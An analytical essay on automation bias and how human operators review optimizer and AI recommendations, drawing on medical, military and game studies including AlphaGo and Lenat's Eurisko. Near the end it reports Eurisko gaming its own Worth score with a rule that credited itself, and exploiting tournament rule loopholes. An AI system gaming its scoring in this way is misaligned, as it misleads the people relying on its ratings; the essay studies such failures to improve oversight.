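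*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All were attending or had attended university, and nearly all were 25 or younger. In each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of this advice was wrong.

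The main results come from the easier rounds with an algorithm, in which people could check the answer themselves. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues counted algorithm aversion in 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, so it was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these rounds, including those with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and accuracy in practice.

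The figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of these included an algorithm's advice, which makes about 524 rounds. Kahn and colleagues report 516, so they apparently did not exclude rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at the start, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

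In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time. If they were equally accurate under time pressure, they started with a wrong answer in about 60 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. They switched to the correct answer in 29, so they refused good advice about half the time they needed it. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 20 of about 200 rounds, or 10%. With this rough correction, aversion still looks more common than automation bias.

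Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but the cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at the task; the public's accuracy in practice was only 52%. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The experiment measured only errors of commission, because nobody could correct an answer without first receiving advice.

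The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested rather than still in testing (8.5% compared with 4.6%). The correctness of the advice was random, so the description gave no information about whether it was right. Outside an experiment, a record of testing is a good reason to trust a system, but an operator who reads that a planner has been "extensively validated" is in a similar position to the cadets unless the test results are included.

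### Experts who get wrong advice

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumor cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained experts do this for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. But the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct judgment was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical research. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

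Since the answers were percentages, the experts could also move only part of the way toward the AI's estimate. The *weight of advice* measures this. If a person's first estimate is I, the advice is A and the final estimate is F, then

weight of advice = (F − I)/(A − I)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

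Averaging two estimates is sensible when they are independent and of similar quality, but not when one of them is absurd. Suppose an operator expects a menu to include at most three bouillon cubes and the system recommends 200. If the operator gives the recommendation a weight of 0.5, the revised menu has about 100 cubes, which is still absurd even though the operator has cut the recommendation roughly in half.

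A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects physicians from a language model's errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

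However, the trial had no group without AI, so the physicians who got flawed advice may not have done worse than they would have alone. They did worse than colleagues who got unaltered advice on every case, but part of that 14-point gap could come from missing the benefit of good advice rather than from being misled.

A study of mammograms found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82% and 46% right, respectively. By contrast, Beck and colleagues found that making the first three suggestions all correct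 or all wrong had no clear effect on how people judged later ones.

A trial with pathologists who examined lung tissue had milder results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that in 12 of those a pathologist made a harmful error by adopting its answer. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the ones the model got wrong, so the total harm was small mainly because the model was rarely wrong.

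### Do experts resist better than online workers?

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make judgments such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no knowledge of the subject and nothing at stake, and they earned more by working quickly. When experts did tasks that matched their own work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly.

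The medical experiments only partly support this. Experience reduced reliance on the AI in the tumor cell study and reduced the damage in the mammogram study. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, also found that higher training was strongly protective, though it included only about 20 residents. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions.

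One possible reason is that no patient's care depends on a test case, so a radiologist who would look twice at a real mammogram may not do so for the thirtieth image in an experiment. Yet automation bias also occurs in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

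None of these experiments had people review a whole plan. A pathologist or a cadet knows what kinds of answer are possible and can compare the advice with an image. Someone who reviews a plan may have to imagine what would happen if people carried it out, which is harder. But a reviewer is more likely to catch 500 gallons of vinegar than a tumor estimate that is 15 points too high. It is therefore uncertain how often operators approve absurd plans, but expertise alone doesn't prevent people from following bad advice.

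### The cost of refusing good advice

An operator could avoid every error of commission by rejecting every recommendation, but in the study by Chanda and colleagues, that would have made the physicians less accurate. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the program was right, and the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 of them. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the program was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Physicians therefore missed more than three times as many correct answers by refusing good advice as by accepting bad advice.

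The refusal rate (36%) was about the same as the wrongful acceptance rate (35%). The counts differ so much because the program was right far more often than it was wrong when it and its operator disagreed. If a system is usually wrong in such disagreements, skepticism is the better policy.

The same point applies to Beck and colleagues' finding that workers with a negative view of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong values. Four of the seven suggestions that counted toward accuracy were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. If the program had been right 95% of the time, the skeptics might have done worse, since they also rejected more correct values.

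Refusing good advice can be as deadly as following bad advice. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

An operator's skepticism should also depend on what each mistake costs. Suppose a good plan saves $1,000 compared with the current one and an absurd plan costs $100,000. Approving a plan unchecked then saves money on average only if the chance that it is absurd is below about 1%. If an absurd plan would cost only $5,000, the limit is about 17%.

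### A hundred hours of review every hour

If a system makes 6,000 proposals an hour and each takes a minute to review, a company would need 100 people reviewing without a break. A lone reviewer would have 0.6 seconds per proposal. Such a rate is realistic, since the software in DASH-2 worked at a pace of about 4,500 plans an hour.

A minute isn't much time to check a plan, either. The workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables and still misjudged about a third of them.

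A large number of proposals becomes hard to review when people want to carry out most of them, as when a program orders stock for every product in a chain of stores. A planner that drafts 6,000 itineraries and recommends the best one leaves people only one plan to review, though choosing from so many makes that plan more likely to have an inflated score.

If a system makes 6,000 proposals an hour and a reviewer reads 60 of them, she sees 1%. If one proposal in a thousand is absurd, six arrive every hour, and she comes across one about every 17 hours. The rest go through unread, even if she recognizes every absurd proposal she sees.

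When faults are that rare, an operator who approves every plan without reading it is right 99.9% of the time. One who reads carefully for two days and finds nothing will be tempted to stop reading. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate system can still be safer even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of absurd plans. Suppose one plan in 100 is absurd and reviewers catch 80% of these, so two in every 1,000 plans are absurd and get through. A better system makes only one absurd plan in 1,000, but its reviewers have grown careless and catch just 20%. The number that get through falls to 0.8 in 1,000, a 2.5-fold drop compared with the tenfold drop in absurd plans.

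Whether a bad plan gets past its operators also depends on what happens to plans that nobody has read. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a scale of ten levels of automation from earlier work by Parasuraman and colleagues. At level five, the computer carries out a suggestion only if a person approves it. At level six, it carries out the suggestion unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. Both rules nominally put a person in charge, but if plans needing 100 hours of review arrive every hour, requiring approval holds up most of them, while allowing a veto lets most of them through unread.

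A program can reduce reviewers' work by sending them only the plans that are unusual, expensive or hard to reverse. But a filter that measures risk with the planner's own model will pass dangerous plans that the model rates as safe, as the robot arm's safety filter did.

### What helps the people who review

The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets did better than the public, but the two groups differed in too many other ways to credit the cadets' education. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of training. That trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with, so the course may have helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus of 0.75 pounds for the most accurate 10% of workers had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying their best.

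Another remedy is for operators to form their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which this led to more appropriate use of AI and more accurate decisions. But the cadets and the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and some of them still gave up correct answers. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources as either a first or a second opinion. So the order probably matters less than one might hope.

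For plans, judging first also uses up the time that planning software is meant to save. A quicker version would be to write down a rough range for the main quantities before opening the plan, such as "no more than five bouillon cubes a day". The experiments described here did not test this, but it would at least give the operator an independent number to compare with the recommendation.

Some organizations require operators to justify their decisions. The effect probably depends on which decisions need a justification. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers accepted more wrong suggestions, which the abstract emphasizes, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference after statistical adjustment for other factors.

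Requiring extra work only for rejections makes operators reject fewer plans. This helps if they reject too many, but does harm if a wrong approval is the worse mistake. When an absurd plan could do great damage, it makes more sense to require a reason for approval. But operators can copy that reason from the planner's justification or have a language model write it. A form that requires a specific fact, such as the largest quantity in the plan and where it came from, is harder to fill in without looking at the plan.

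The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. They judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a colored traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

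The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it drew attention to particular cases, while a general accuracy figure applies equally to good and bad recommendations. But the light may work less well outside the trial. Researchers had inserted the errors, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. Models may fail to detect their own mistakes, and the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly made the same wrong predictions.

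A warning light shows that something may be wrong but not what. Operators could also see what a plan gives up. Ziadeh and Knoche report mixed results for displays of evidence against a recommendation. In some studies, people felt better informed and spent longer on the decision, while in others the display only added to their mental workload. A short comparison with the current plan might add less. For the delivery driver whose hour-long break the optimizer removed, it would need two lines:

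| | Current plan | Proposed plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parcels delivered | 90 | 102 |
| Driver's break | 60 minutes | 0 minutes |

A fluent summary of the same plan might accurately describe a "streamlined schedule with 13% more deliveries". The table makes the loss as easy to see as the gain. The table is also easier to produce than a better objective, because the designers only have to record the length of the break, not decide how many parcels a minute of rest is worth. The operator can judge that for each plan. But someone still has to think of including the break, and a long list of every recorded quantity would hide it again. A program could put the largest changes at the top, including changes in quantities that do not affect the score.

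## Telling an absurd plan from a good unfamiliar one

A reviewer who rejects every strange plan will rarely approve a terrible one, but will also lose the main benefit of an optimizer, which is finding plans that people would not. This is the main objection to the argument, and it means that strangeness alone is not a good enough reason to reject a plan. Two programs whose strange plans won are useful test cases.

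### Move 37

In game 2 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoid this because it lets the opponent take territory along the side. Google Arts & Culture says the move went against all conventional teaching and that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the commentator Michael Redmond took it for a transmission error. That was a reasonable first guess, and he could rule it out by looking at the board.

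The figure of one in ten thousand describes what people do, not how good the move is. AlphaGo estimated the two separately. One of its neural networks had learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict an expert's next move, and the search started from those predictions. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, each simulation followed the move with the highest

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N)

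Q is the move's average evaluation so far, P is the predicted probability that an expert would play it, and N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. A move with a P of 30% starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large as that of move 37. The search has to simulate that move about 3,000 times before its bonus falls to the level of move 37's when untried. The search therefore favored moves that human experts were likely to play, and move 37 must have overcome its smaller bonus through better evaluations.

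AlphaGo won game 2 by resignation, as *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records, but a win is weak evidence that any one move was good. Lee's celebrated move 78 won game 4, yet *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond became convinced it "didn't actually work". Better evidence for AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 came three years later from KataGo, a program that other people had built. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) shows that KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move. Some odd moves are harder to judge. After game 5, Hassabis wrote that an early move by AlphaGo had looked like a mistake but could have been creative.

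### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in several fields. One was designing a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on warships. Each ship required about 50 design choices, often with around ten options each, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that the battles needed little tactical skill and that fleet design mostly decided who won.

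Lenat entered the game's rules by hand, along with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed this fleet at random, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided the next changes. It simulated some 10,000 battles before the first tournament, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

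The fleet that Lenat entered in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. Almost all his opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the opponent sank 50 of Eurisko's ships in four exchanges of fire but had only one ship left. Lenat won the tournament. He won again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules, with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armor, though experienced players jeered at both fleets.

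It is hard to tell how much of this was Eurisko's work. Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He also says that the program came up with all the innovative designs. The percentages are only his impression, and one participant in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, suspects that 40% is too generous. Another suggests that automating the dice rolls and bookkeeping may explain much of the success, because it let Lenat test far more fleets than anyone could by hand. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, which suggests that a player could come close to the winning design without Eurisko.

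Lenat's title also came from only one of three separate tournaments in 1981, with no playoff between the winners, according to *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post. His fleet would probably have beaten the other two winners, whose fleets were conventional. Most of the other details come from Lenat himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) describes finding Lenat's files in a Stanford archive, which may make it possible to check some of those details. Another programmer has since run Eurisko with almost no changes, though White_Flame does not report that it has designed another winning fleet.

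### A success or a loophole

Lenat described Eurisko's findings as anomalies, lucky interactions between rules and "unrealistic loopholes", and did not claim to have learned anything about real warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit killed one person and had no effect on the ship. The 1981 fleet list in *Note to Self* includes no ship with a crew of 101, so this trick may belong to the 1982 fleet. Most of the 1981 ships carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed hits that would otherwise have damaged something else.

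Some Traveller players argue that the 1981 ships were not legal. The organizers evidently accepted them, since they let the result stand and rewrote the rules for the following year. In an earlier paper, Lenat says that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed.

Whether the fleets were a success depends on what the rules were for. Lenat took them as the rules of a contest, where a good fleet is one that wins, so a crew of 101 is clever. If a navy had used the same rules to decide which ships to build, the crew of 101 would have exploited a crude rule about casualties, and the navy would have wasted its money. The organizers presumably also wanted people to enjoy the tournament, but most of Lenat's opponents gave up within minutes. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers asked him not to come back and said they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time.

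In Go, winning is the whole objective, because players do not use the game to predict anything else. They can also check a move like AlphaGo's move 37 by playing on. Neither condition holds for a diet or a budget. In Dantzig's diet program, dry weight was only a proxy for fullness. A program that balances a city's budget by cutting bridge repairs may meet its target for ten years before a bridge has to close. Even then, nobody can find out how a budget that kept the repairs would have turned out.

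Eurisko also produced failures when its score was a proxy for something else. It rated each of its own rules of thumb with a number called Worth, which was meant to reflect the rule's usefulness. Johnson describes a new rule whose Worth kept rising. Lenat found that all it did was look for concepts with a high Worth and list itself as their creator. In circuit design, the program proposed a memory cell that would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist, but chips are not made that way. These failures came from the same program as the winning fleets and were no stranger than the fleets.

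### The odds after a check

Outside games, most startling plans at the top of a ranking are probably bad, because a wide search tends to pick out plans that were scored too high by mistake. Suppose 5% of them are good, and a check passes 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 startling plans, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The check passes 45 good plans and 95 bad ones, so only 45 of the 140 plans that pass, or about 32%, are good. The check is right 90% of the time, but most of the plans it passes are bad because bad plans far outnumbered good ones to begin with.

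A second check that is equally accurate and errs independently of the first passes about 40 of the 45 good plans and 10 of the 95 bad ones. A plan that passes both is about 81% likely to be good. The odds that a plan is good start at 1 to 19, and each check it passes multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 19 after the first and 81 to 19 after the second.

A second check adds little if it uses the same data and assumptions as the first, because it will pass most of the bad plans that the first one passed. Suppose it passes 90% of those bad plans and 98% of the good ones. The chance that an approved plan is good then rises only from 32% after the first check to 34% after the second. An operator who sees two approvals may be much more confident than that.

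The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Startling plans that are good | After one check | After two independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

A reviewer of AlphaGo's moves could reasonably start near the bottom of the table, because the program was stronger than its reviewers and had an exact model of the rules. Dantzig should have started near the top, because his diet program had recommended vinegar, bouillon cubes and bran. For other systems, a reviewer can get the figure from a record of past recommendations and their outcomes.

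Checks also reject some good plans, and two checks reject about a fifth of them. An operator who refuses every startling plan rejects all the good ones. If only 5% are good, that operator is still right 95% of the time, which is one way algorithm aversion can look like good judgment.

### Four tests in order of cost

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because they leave fewer plans for the ones that take more. In the example, one check cuts 1,000 plans to 140. The tests should also check for different faults, so that a later test can catch a bad plan that an earlier one misses.

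The easiest check is to work out what the plan sacrifices compared with the current one. Eurisko's 1981 fleet did very well in battle but typically lost 50 ships. The fleet list gives most of them a crew of 131, so if nobody escaped, about 6,500 people would have died in each victory. The losses didn't matter in the tournament, because the organizers restored the winner's fleet after every battle. A real admiral would have to fight the next battle with the remaining 46 ships. The comparison takes a few minutes and doesn't require the operator to understand how the program found the plan.

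This test misses losses that nobody records, such as a decline in the well-being of an online community. It also misses plans that fail for some other reason, such as a wrong price in a table. And it can count against a good plan, since nearly every plan gives something up. Move 37 did concede territory, for example, but a reviewer who rejected it for that reason would have been wrong.

The next test is to rerun the program with a single input changed or removed, to see whether the plan depends on it. Dantzig's vinegar depended on one line in a food table. Lenat's 1981 fleet included tiny, agile ships that were almost impossible to hit. If he was losing, he could leave one to hold off the enemy while the rest withdrew, made repairs and came back. In the final, he explained this to his opponent, who surrendered without fighting. The tactic depended on the rule that allowed repairs, and when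 the organizers banned repairs for 1982, those ships became almost useless. A player can rely completely on a published rule, but a planner whose model returns damaged equipment to service overnight should check whether that is possible in practice.

A plan that depends on one input may still be good, because the input may be correct. The test mainly helps the operator decide what to look up. It does not detect errors that many inputs share, or faults in the model itself, such as the omission of the rival from the shop's pricing model.

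A test that takes more work is to check whether an independently built model gives a similar evaluation. KataGo provided this check for move 37, but like AlphaGo it combines a neural network with a tree search, so the two programs may share some weaknesses. A single system can also have some of this independence built in. AlphaGo evaluated positions both with its value network and by quickly playing games out to the end. Silver and colleagues found that weighting the two equally won at least 95% of games against versions with other combinations.

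Agreement means little if the two models share their errors, and disagreement can be misleading too. Traveller's designers concluded from a detailed linear program of their own game that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. An operator who had consulted it in 1981 would have rejected the winning design. Lenat doesn't explain why the linear program was wrong, but some of the rules were far from linear. For example, a hit left 10 people on a ship with a crew of 100, but 100 people on a ship with a crew of 101. When two models disagree, it is therefore worth finding the assumption they differ on before trusting either.

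The last test is a small, reversible trial, such as Dantzig's cup of bouillon. If the shop had charged $7 in one branch for a day, it would have noticed the missing customers, even though its model did not include the rival. Because a trial doesn't rely on a model, it can reveal faults that every model shares.

A trial can be worthwhile even for a plan that is probably bad. Suppose that a good plan saves $1,000, a bad one costs $5,000 if the operator adopts it outright, and a trial costs $200 and always shows which it is. Adopting a plan with an 81% chance of being good loses $140 on average. Trying out a plan with a 32% chance of being good, and adopting it only if it works, gains $120 on average.

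Real trials are less reliable. A plan that causes a disaster on one day in a hundred has about a 90% chance of getting through a ten-day trial without one, and the trial would have to run for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of catching one. Some harm appears only slowly, or only when everyone adopts the plan. For example, a rival may ignore a price change in one branch but respond to the same change in 50. Other decisions can't be tried on a small scale first. AlphaGo could not take move 37 back, so it had to rely on simulated games, and closing a hospital for a week wouldn't show a city what closing it for good would do.

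The order of the tests can depend on their cost. An online shop can raise a price for an afternoon and then lower it, which may be cheaper than building a second model of its customers. If so, the shop should run the trial first, as long as someone has already checked what the plan would sacrifice.
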